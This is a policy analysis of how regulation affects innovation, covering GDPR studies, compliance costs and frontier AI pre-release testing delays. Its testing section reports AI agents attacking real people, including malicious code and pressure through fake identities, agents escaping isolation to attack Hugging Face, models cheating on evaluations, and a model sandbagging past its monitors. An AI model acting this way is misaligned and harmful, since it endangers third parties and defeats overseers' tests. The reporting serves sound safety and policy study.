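Profits are a poor measure of innovation, since a company can earn less and invent just as much. Other researchers have therefore studied investment in start-ups. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared deals in the EU with deals in the United States and elsewhere between January 2014 and April 2019. The number of monthly EU deals fell by 26.1 per cent relative to American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), by INFORMS, the association that published the study. The fall was about 31 per cent for companies that depended heavily on data and 34 per cent for early-stage deals. It was largest in the first six months after the regulation took effect.

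A follow-up study by Jia, Jin and colleagues, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), found that EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21 per cent in number and 13 per cent in value, relative to deals in American start-ups. Among European investors the falls were 13 and 4.5 per cent, neither of them statistically significant. Americans also became more likely to join deals led by European investors, perhaps because a local partner could better judge whether a start-up complied with the law. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary by the research organisation NBER, estimates the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and reports that the decline eased over time.

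These are large effects, but the method may exaggerate them. If an American investor backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the European count falls by one deal and the American count rises by one, so the gap widens by two. Europe has still lost a deal, but the percentage overstates how much investment disappeared. NBER discloses that two of the researchers had financial support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

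Not every lost investment deal means the loss of an invention people would have valued. Some of the start-ups that failed to raise money may have planned to sell personal data without clear consent, which the GDPR was meant to discourage. But the fall in deals among new companies is harder to dismiss, because young firms have few other sources of money while they develop a product.

### Apps that disappeared

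*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared from the store around the time enforcement of the GDPR began, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2 per cent.

The apps that vanished accounted for only about 3.3 per cent of total usage. The missing new apps matter more, because the law seems to have stopped many that would have succeeded. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, nearly as much as the number of all new apps. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, the GDPR would mainly have stopped the failures. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from the app market. That estimate comes from a model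 in which the GDPR removes apps at random, and it describes a distant future in which every app dates from after the law. It does not count the value of privacy.

The study has no control group, which is its main weakness. The GDPR applies to developers everywhere, and apps disappeared at similar rates inside and outside the EU. Within a year, 42 per cent of apps from EU developers were gone, compared with 38 to 50 per cent in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Any other change that affected the whole market in 2018 would have produced the same pattern. In those years Google was removing apps that broke its privacy policies, although Janßen and colleagues argue that the dates do not fit.

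Other evidence suggests that the GDPR did remove many apps, though the exact share is doubtful. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to location or contacts, were nearly twice as likely to disappear in the first quarter as apps that did not. New apps also became rarer on Apple's store, which Google does not control. Of the 650 German developers the researchers surveyed, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it.

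The app market that remained after the GDPR was somewhat more private. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about half to about 44 per cent, though part of that drop continued an earlier trend.

### Gains in privacy technology

A rule can also lead companies to invent ways of complying with it. Frey and Presidente found that firms relying on European digital suppliers raised their research spending after 2018 and filed more patents in privacy-related fields, such as software that manages people's consent to sharing their data. Firms that only sold to European consumers showed no such increase, and the patent result comes from a small part of the sample.

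The total number of patents did not change, so companies apparently moved some of their inventive effort to privacy rather than increasing it. Whether that was a gain depends on what they would have invented otherwise. Some privacy inventions, such as better encryption, are useful under any rules, while a consent manager has little value without consent rules. Vinals Musquera and Brennen also report research in which firms turned from radically new products to incremental improvements, and other research that linked some privacy rules to small increases in consumer trust.

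Environmental rules have had similarly mixed effects. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who concluded that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This is only partly encouraging for AI safety, because a rule that requires tests for dangerous abilities may lead to better tests but not necessarily better models.

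### How far the privacy results apply to frontier AI

The GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which apps need to earn money from targeted advertisements. Among the German developers who relied on advertising, 38 per cent reported lower revenue under the new rules. Testing whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen takes staff and computing power, but it does not remove a source of income unless the model fails. A testing duty would therefore probably cost companies less than the privacy studies suggest.

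The firms also differ. Many of the apps that disappeared earned almost nothing, so even a few days of legal work could make them not worth keeping. A frontier developer spends heavily on each model and is unlikely to abandon it over the cost of publishing a report. The GDPR also allows larger fines. Its maximum for a company with $500 million in revenue is at least twenty times the $1 million that New York's RAISE Act allows for a first violation.

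The privacy studies could understate the cost of safety rules, because under the GDPR a company can usually launch a product without waiting for official approval. A rule that requires a model to pass a test before release could cost a company months of sales, and the GDPR data can't be used to estimate that delay.

The results on suppliers are probably the most applicable to AI. Frey and Presidente found that firms buying digital products and services from European companies lost about 2.2 per cent of their profits, a slightly larger effect than the direct one from selling to Europeans. They think European suppliers passed their costs on. Small AI companies that build on large developers' models could also pay more, even under a rule that exempts them, though the increase may be very small if the developer can spread the cost of compliance over millions of customers.

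### Fixed costs and size thresholds

Suppose a safety law costs every company $1 million a year. That is 20 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $5 million and 0.2 per cent for one with revenue of $500 million. If both made a 10 per cent profit before the law, the small company goes from earning $500,000 to losing $500,000, while the large company's profit falls from $50 million to $49 million.

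Exempting small firms avoids this loss, but a company that grows past the threshold suddenly has to pay to comply. In France, for example, a firm that reaches 50 employees has to create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, set up a health and safety committee, and meet several other labour rules. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used data on French firms to test whether those approaching the threshold behaved differently.

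The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees, the size at which the rules start to apply. Firms normally innovate more when demand for their exports grows, since they have more to gain, but those just under the threshold responded much less. They seem to have avoided growth that would bring them under the rules.

Aghion and colleagues fitted a model of competing firms to these patterns to estimate the effect on the whole economy. They estimated that the rules acted like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduced total innovation by 5.7 per cent, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. Most of the loss came from firms above the size threshold innovating less, and relatively little from firms staying small. The rules discouraged minor patents but had no measurable effect on radical ones. Aghion and colleagues suggest that a firm has little reason to cross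 the threshold for a small improvement, but a breakthrough would take it well past the threshold and easily cover the cost.

Aghion and colleagues studied labour rules, and other studies of labour rules have found different results. They cite research across countries in which job protection reduced radical innovation but did not affect minor innovation, the reverse of their own result, and research in which it increased innovation. They also counted only the costs of the rules, and wrote in a summary of the work that there could still be net benefits if people value job security highly enough.

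For AI laws, the French evidence suggests setting thresholds where the added cost is small for a company of that size. With the $1 million duty above, a company crossing New York's $500 million line would lose about 2 per cent of its profit. That is close to the French figure, but a frontier developer whose revenue doubles in a year is unlikely to stop at $499 million to avoid the duty. A $5 million threshold would be far more harmful, because the duty would cost a company crossing it twice its profit. Lawmakers who want to cover small developers of dangerous models could give them cheaper duties, as New York does, or phase in the full duties over several years.

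### Forecast costs and measured costs

Nobody knows what a rule will cost before it takes effect, and forecasts often come from people with a stake in the answer. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared official forecasts for 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules with what researchers measured afterwards. The forecasts overestimated total cost for twelve rules and underestimated it for six.

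The best-known example of a regulation costing less than industry predicted is the American programme to cut sulfur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. Early industry estimates of the cost were as high as $1,500 per ton. By the late 1990s, a permit to emit a ton cost about $150, and many people attributed the difference to unforeseen innovations.

Discounting every cost forecast would be a mistake. Many forecasts of total cost were too high because the rule removed less pollution than officials expected, so it also did less good. For rules from the two main American agencies, forecasts of the cost of removing each unit of pollution were too low about as often as they were too high. They were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which leave firms free to look for the cheapest method. Forecasters misjudge benefits as well. The Cato Institute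 reports a later set of reviews in which officials had overestimated the benefits of 10 out of 22 environmental rules or requirements by at least 25 per cent, and underestimated six.

Harrington and colleagues tested the government's cost forecasts and considered industry's only as a possible influence on them, so their count does not show how far companies exaggerate. They also measured only direct spending. If a rule had led a company to cancel a research project, neither the forecast nor the measured cost would have included the loss. Their work is therefore a reason to doubt early estimates of compliance costs, but it has little bearing on whether rules reduce innovation.

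The American state laws on frontier AI let each developer choose its own tests, which makes them similar in one way to the incentive-based rules. That should let companies find cheaper ways to comply, and the cost may turn out lower than they predict.

### What the EU AI Act costs a firm

The best-known cost estimates for AI rules are forecasts. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that the proposed EU AI Act could add about 17 per cent to the cost of a high-risk system if the developer was not already doing any of the required work. A company without a quality management system (a set of documented procedures for checking its products) might also have to spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to create one.

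The Center for Data Innovation used the study to calculate a much larger total, warning that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. Researchers who had worked on the study objected that its 17 per cent figure applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems, and was a maximum that careful developers would not reach.

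The objection makes a large difference to the estimated total. If a tenth of all AI spending goes to high-risk systems, a 17 per cent overhead on that tenth adds 1.7 per cent to the total. The true figure could be higher, since high-risk systems may cost more than average to build. But a ten-person company whose only product is hiring software spends all its money on a high-risk system, and the fixed cost of a quality management system could take a large part of its budget.

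Neither side's figures apply to frontier developers. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models; lawmakers added those duties later. Actual costs will take time to measure because the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. In the United States, California's frontier law has been in force for less than a year, and the framework requirements in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect. Until researchers can study those laws, any precise figure for what safety rules cost frontier AI is a forecast.

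### Uncertainty about the rules

Vinals Musquera and Brennen, of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, reviewed studies of regulation and innovation for Brookings, a Washington think tank, in April 2026. They found no consistent pattern in the effects of regulation itself. Regulation can raise costs and push firms towards minor improvements, but it can also set common standards and build trust. Regulatory uncertainty had a much more consistent effect, with firms that faced it investing less or waiting.

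Waiting can be sensible even when the expected rule is mild. Suppose a start-up is choosing between two product designs, and a pending law would make one of them illegal. If the legislature will vote in six months, the company may do best to build neither until then, because it cannot recover money spent on the wrong one. If a strict law were already in force, the company could start on the legal design today.

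In the review's most useful example, companies that introduce the first medical device of a new kind spend about a third longer in the American approval process than companies that follow with similar devices. The delay shrinks when the regulator publishes objective guidance, even though the rules stay strict. A published test with a stated pass mark might save AI developers time in the same way, but researchers would first have to agree on one.

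Some of the GDPR evidence also fits this account. The law relies on general principles whose meaning the courts had not yet settled, and large platforms announced how they would comply only around the day enforcement began. American investors, who knew less about European law, cut their investment more than European investors did, then gradually returned. One German developer told Janßen and colleagues about removing several small apps, partly because of the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation".

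However, the review's evidence does not fully support its title, which says that uncertainty "is what actually holds back innovation". Vinals Musquera and Brennen accept that the GDPR's obligations probably hurt innovation too. Some of the studies they rely on concern different kinds of uncertainty, such as uncertainty about monetary policy. New rules nearly always leave some doubt about what they mean, so researchers can seldom separate the effect of that doubt from the effect of the rules' requirements.

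If uncertainty does discourage investment, delaying and reversing AI rules may do some of the harm that critics attribute to the rules themselves. A developer that began preparing for New York's RAISE Act in June 2025 would have spent money on duties that the final text dropped nine months later, while a competitor that did nothing would have saved that money. After a few such changes, companies learn to ignore a deadline until it is very close, and those that take safety rules seriously lose the most money.

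In a related criticism, Vinals Musquera and Brennen argue that the executive order Trump signed in late 2025 against "burdensome" state AI laws could discourage the innovation it was supposed to protect. The order set up a task force to challenge such laws, and until courts decide the cases, companies cannot be sure which laws they must obey.

Delaying a rule can sometimes reduce uncertainty. If the technical standards that firms need are not ready, a single postponement to a fixed date can be easier to plan around than a deadline they cannot meet. Repeal could also reduce uncertainty if everyone expected it to last, but that is hard to believe in the United States, where one president's AI testing requirements lasted fifteen months before the next revoked them. The harm from reversals is inferred from other industries, and none of these studies compares investment in AI before and after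 a government postponed or withdrew a safety rule.

The same reasoning counts against vague safety rules. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have left developers to guess what a court might regard as an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and that uncertainty would have remained even if the state had never amended the text.

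## How much delay pre-release testing causes

The delay from pre-release testing is easier to estimate than most other burdens of safety rules. A testing rule delays a release only if it lengthens the time between when a developer finishes a model and when it releases it.

### What happens before a release

Developers usually start testing before a model is finished. Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions, and testers can work on one while engineers improve the next. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the outside testers OpenAI recruited for GPT-4o had early versions about ten weeks before its launch in May 2024. As the model nears completion, the developer measures its dangerous abilities, adds safeguards, tries to break them, and writes a public report called a system card.

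OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether the models it launched in mid-2026 could help with cyberattacks, help make biological or chemical weapons, or speed up AI research. OpenAI also replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model writing the last reply, to forecast how often it would break the rules. An automated search for jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. On 10,000 such chips, this would take about three days. Human testing is harder to speed up because experts need time to learn how a model behaves and to design tests for it.

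Outside testers include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and private groups such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. OpenAI named all five in its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The developer usually decides who gets access. In September 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic left the institute out of the tests of Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

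Outside testing tends to delay sales more than research, because much of a company's other work can continue during the tests. Anthropic let customers try Claude Fable 5 before its release, and they ran their own tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished safety tests of its model only after its own staff were widely using it. A company can also train its next model during the tests, unless it chooses to delay that too, as Anthropic did when it postponed a training run.

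A test is more disruptive when staff must wait for it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment tests that the model must pass before it can be used internally. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The wait also slows any researchers who were counting on the new model to write code or run experiments.

### How long testers have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The word "reckless" in that title came from one of the testers.

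Published figures only partly support the report. miclchen used an AI model to collect testing times from system cards and testers' reports, then spot-checked the results. METR had o1-preview for six days in September 2024 and an early version of GPT-4.5 for seven days before its release in February 2025. But METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 in summer 2025, so OpenAI did not keep shortening the time. The GPT-4 figure is also less certain than it looks, because the model's system card gives the date when OpenAI began recruiting testers, about seven months before launch, but not how long they had access.

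Some testing periods in 2026 were very short. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, AISI had three working days with it and CAISI had a week. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and similar behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. In April, SecureBio had eight days to test two versions of GPT-5.5 for biological risks. In a Future of Life Institute survey, two companies said their longest period of continuous outside access was more than two weeks, and neither chose the option of more than three.

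Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, an appropriate period for most evaluations is at least 20 business days, or about four weeks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers often get much less time.

### Calculating the added delay

A rule that requires 30 days of access does not necessarily delay a release by 30 days, because the developer may already have planned to wait for part of that time. The added delay is the required access period minus the gap that already exists between the finished model and its release, and it is never less than zero:

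**added delay = max(0, required period − existing gap)**

The voluntary federal framework allows up to 30 days of government access, and a Senate bill proposes 45. If a company normally releases a model 20 days after finishing it, a 30-day requirement adds 10 days and a 45-day requirement adds 25. If it normally waits 60 days, neither requirement delays the release.

Companies rarely publish the date when they finish a model, so the table uses the date when an outsider first had access as a rough substitute. It applies the formula to five releases for which miclchen gives both that date and the release date.

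| Model | First reported outside access | Release | Existing gap | Delay added by 30 days | Delay added by 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days | 21 days | 36 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days | 2 days | 17 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days | 23 days | 38 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days | 19 days | 34 days |
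| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days | 18 days | 33 days |

For most of these models, a 30-day rule would have delayed release by about three weeks and a 45-day rule by about five. The true delay would be shorter if the model was ready before outsiders saw it. It would be longer if the rule required outsiders to test the final version and they had seen only an unfinished one, as AISI did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

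The delay therefore depends on how finished a model must be when the testing period begins. If a nearly finished version is enough, a company can avoid most of the wait by inviting testers earlier, but the public may then get a version that the testers never saw. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety evaluations. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but that AISI could not properly test the final version.

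Restarting the review period after every change would solve that problem but could cause long delays. If testers found a fault on day 20 of a 30-day review and the fix started a new period, the model would wait at least 50 days in total. Companies would also have a reason not to fix small faults. A shorter retest of whatever had changed would avoid most of this.

Release dates can slip by more than the length of a 45-day review. Google's chief executive said Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026, but it had not appeared by early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Government involvement has also caused a shorter wait. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, says the company began with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. The full system card followed 13 days later.

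### When a company releases a model every 12 days

A wait of several weeks looks more serious when new models appear often. In November 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, or about one every 12 days. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, described the company's release pace as still accelerating.

If reviews can overlap, Google could still release a model every 12 days under a 45-day requirement, with three or four models under review at any time. But each model would come out later. If Google normally left a week between finishing a model and releasing it, the requirement would add 38 days, and its customers would always be about three releases behind where they would have been without it.

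If reviews must run one after another, a 45-day review allows about eight releases a year instead of 30, and a 30-day review allows about twelve. Google would probably combine several small improvements into each release, so customers would lose less than the drop in releases implies, but they would wait longer for each improvement. Earlier in 2026, Google released models more slowly, with four Gemini Flash models in 106 days, or about 14 a year. Even at that rate, reviewing models one at a time for 45 days would cut the number of releases by more than 40 per cent.

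Whether reviews overlap depends largely on the number of qualified testers. AISI ran seven models through the same cyber exercise in July 2026, so it can work on several at once, though a single exercise is much less than a full review. A rule could also save testers' time by requiring less for minor updates. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving testers deeper access when a model's abilities have jumped and more basic access when little has changed. But even their basic level includes at least 20 business days, which is longer than the interval between Google's releases. To avoid a queue, lawmakers would have to shorten the period for small updates or exempt them.

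### What testing has revealed, and the harm it has caused

The delay has to be weighed against what testers find. In July 2026 AISI found that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had acted against real people and organisations during a test of their hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

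When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it reported that its own automated tests had found a low level of misbehaviour, including deception. AISI used a different method and found something important that Anthropic's tests had not made clear. But selected American organisations could already use the model, so the finding came too late to affect the decision to give them access. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so its results do not show how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use.

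The discovery may have helped improve the next model. In later simulations by Anthropic, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic cautioned that the simulations do not predict real behaviour, and the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from AISI's work.

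The other major incident that month harmed Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says the models escaped OpenAI's control.

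The break-in revealed that agents could cooperate on a large scale to cheat, which developers needed to know. But a test caused the break-in, so a waiting period before release would not have protected Hugging Face. A longer waiting period could add to the danger if testers spent the time running capable models in badly secured systems. Anthropic found four more incidents in which a configuration mistake let models that were supposed to be in a simulation reach the open internet.

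Faulty tests contributed to the July incidents too. Many of the OpenAI agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and some of AISI's instructions led agents to conclude wrongly that their tasks were impossible. AISI has since promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better checks that tasks can be solved. These precautions take time to set up, so they are harder to carry out when a deadline leaves testers only a few days.

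Delay can also reduce safety. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 to be better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. If that is right, delaying its release keeps a useful tool from people who defend computer systems, unless they get controlled early access.

Suppose a three-week delay costs customers and the developer $100 million in total, and testing has a 1 per cent chance of preventing a disaster. The delay is worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than $10 billion. An epidemic that a model helped cause might easily cost more than that, while the harm from a minor update to a cheap chatbot probably would not. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the comparison is a reason to base the length of the review on the model's abilities instead of using one period for every release.

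### Whether unreliable tests justify waiting

Critics can object that the tests are too unreliable to be worth any delay. METR (2026) provided some of the best evidence for this when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests, so the result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

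| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours |

The margin of error for the middle estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress.

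Models may also hide what they can do. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to perform badly on purpose during evaluations, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. A low score on a dangerous task is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, although the result does not show that Astra would hide its abilities without being told to.

Supporters of testing reply that unreliable tests are a reason to give testers more time. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they can seldom design new tests or repeat ones that failed. With longer access, they can build tests for the particular model and run them often enough to reduce the effect of chance, which makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there. Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 fits this account.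 But Charnock and colleagues do not measure how many more problems testers find in a fourth week than in a first, so they do not show that 45 days is better than 30.

More time helps when testers have run too few trials or have not finished building a test. It helps much less when a model cheats or deliberately underperforms, since repeating the same test may produce the same misleading score. In those cases testers need to see the model's reasoning, its internal workings or records of how staff have used it. METR argues that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are merely learning to avoid detection, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. A rule that guaranteed testers 45 days but only ordinary access could therefore cause most of the delay without much of the benefit.

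The evaluator's independence also matters, and extra weeks of testing would not provide it. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR said OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

Some of the deeper testing can take place outside the release schedule. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a fixed month. Testers who already know a company's models and systems should need less time at the next release, and they can look for dangers that arise while staff are using an unreleased model.

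## How the argument reaches lawmakers

Few legislators can work out how long a test would delay a model, so they rely on people who know the industry, many of whom work for it. AI companies can answer official requests for comment, hire lobbyists, help draft rules, fund research and election campaigns, and influence which problems politicians discuss. Critics fear that this leads to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry instead of the public.

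### What news reports show about industry influence

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms by which companies can capture AI regulation. The list draws on studies of other industries, such as tobacco and oil, and on news reports that seven experts discussed every week for more than ten months. It covers direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure on other businesses, evasion of existing laws, and influence over research and public debate.

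The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from experts' collection of articles about AI regulation and efforts to shape it. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, when governments were holding AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The researchers selected these from 24,629 search results. They kept only articles from Reuters, which an outside analysis had rated the most reliable source, used headlines to narrow the list to 181 relevant articles, and sampled from those.

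Two people read each article separately and marked the mechanisms it described, along with any argument used to justify them. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any label they could not agree on.

The researchers found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, with at least one in all but 11 articles. In 49 articles they also found arguments defending the industry's position, including four forms of the barrier argument. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest, including talk of an AI race, came next, and competitiveness appeared in 12.

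The counts show that the barrier argument appears regularly in news about AI rules, but they are a poor guide to how often companies use each mechanism. The researchers found lobbying in 10 of the 25 articles that experts had collected, but in only 2 of the 75 from Reuters. Lobbying mostly happens in private, so how often it appears in the news depends on what journalists can find out and choose to report.

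News coding also cannot show that a company caused a decision, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a minister meets a chip maker on Monday and on Friday proposes delaying a rule, complaining of red tape. A coder could record the meeting and the complaint, but the minister may have decided weeks earlier. The labels also do not separate sound complaints from self-serving ones. A company that calls two laws inconsistent gets the same label whether or not they conflict.

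A documented change to a legal text is better evidence of influence. For example, the California committee that analysed SB 53 linked the removal of audits to opponents' concerns.

### Setting the agenda

Experts interviewed before the Paris summit also pointed most often to companies' influence over the terms of the debate. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials take up and how they define them. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named control of information. Seven named the high status of people in the industry, and seven named influence over the media. The experts mainly worried that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured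 some goals at the expense of others.

These numbers show which channels the experts had noticed, not how well any of them worked. But agenda-setting is plausibly important because it affects everything that follows. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI and to write an action plan within 180 days. The White House didn't ask the public for suggestions until February. By then the order had already defined the problem as barriers, so anyone who wanted new safety tests had to explain why they would not be another barrier. If companies influenced that definition, they did so before the public consultation began.

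Companies can also shape the agenda without complaining about regulation. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) is a close reading of 75 public documents about safety from three AI chatbot companies. It found that the companies described risks as wide-ranging and urgent, and spread responsibility among themselves, their users and governments, but left it unclear who would be accountable if something went wrong. The companies emphasised internal committees and continuous testing, and called for regulation selectively.

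De and colleagues argue that this language makes the companies look like responsible guardians while limiting outside oversight. A legislator who believed the language might conclude that the companies already manage safety and that a law would only add paperwork, but De and colleagues did not test whether legislators had read or believed the documents. The documents can also help outside oversight, because a company that publicly describes its tests gives critics something to check.

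### What companies asked for in the AI Action Plan

The February 2025 consultation drew 10,068 comments, which the White House published in April. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 closely and used an AI model to sort all of them by type of author and general view of AI. They discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else.

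The industry generally favoured light regulation, and many companies argued that safety requirements were a barrier to innovation. OpenAI wanted federal law to prevent a "patchwork of regulations that risks bogging down innovation". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked the government to protect developers from "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear", and another investor, True Ventures, called compulsory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups".

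But Carvão and colleagues found the private sector "far from monolithic". Anthropic said that if AI systems proved to pose critical national security risks, the government should require companies like itself to test for them. IBM supported impact assessments for high-risk systems but wanted them to be voluntary. The companies' positions often fit their businesses. For example, Meta, which publishes its models' weights, opposed export controls on such models, while Anthropic, which does not publish its weights, wanted formal limits on exporting powerful models.

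The study is less reliable on how the public differed from industry. Its "civil society" group includes individuals and charities, but also trade associations and companies outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan Chase. The AI model that sorted the comments was also instructed to label most comments about American leadership as national security views, so the number labelled as opposed to regulation probably leaves out some versions of the barrier argument. Still, the civil society group included 463 brief, strongly sceptical comments. Many of these commenters objected to the use of creative work without permission, and some wanted AI development to stop.

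The action plan that followed in July 2025 gave different companies some of what they wanted. It put pressure on states with burdensome rules and included the national security evaluations that Anthropic had proposed. A match between a company's submission and a policy is weak evidence of influence, because officials may already have wanted the policy.

### Lobbying, drafting and research

American law requires organisations that lobby Congress to report publicly whom they hired, what they paid and which topics they discussed. These reports do not show how much anyone spends on AI safety rules, as cainhillier found when trying to sort them by subject in *Feeling the Elephant*. For the last quarter of 2024, for instance, Microsoft reported paying one Washington firm $60,000 for work on AI, cloud computing, privacy, government surveillance, patents and other matters. The report did not divide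 the payment by topic or name the legislators involved.

Keyword searches don't reliably pick out the reports that concern AI safety rules. A search for "safety" also returns lobbying about children's use of the internet, and a search for "preemption" returns mostly lobbying about financial rules. Only part of Microsoft's $60,000 was for AI lobbying, so counting all of it would make the total too high and leaving it out would make the total too low. Any single figure for lobbying against AI safety rules therefore depends mostly on how somebody sorted the reports.

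The reports show whom companies hire. One of the three lobbyists on the Microsoft contract had worked for Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat; another had spent eight years with the Republican leader Mitch McConnell; and the third had spent five years at the Justice Department. People with this experience know how a bill moves through Congress and whom to call about it. Officials also move directly into AI companies. Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to the French developer Mistral and a shareholder in it.

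Some companies help write the rules, usually because they employ people who understand the technical details. In Europe, industry helped draft the code of practice for general-purpose models, and Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say the drafts grew weaker at each stage. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois give companies a more direct role, since each large developer writes the safety framework it must follow.

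Companies also fund academic research. According to the studies that Birhane and colleagues reviewed, they pay for doctoral programmes and joint grants, and employ professors who still publish under their university's name. They sponsor the conferences where Birhane, Wei and De presented their papers, so sponsorship does not keep critics out, but it may have more effect on which questions researchers study. Researchers who need a company's data or computing power also have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

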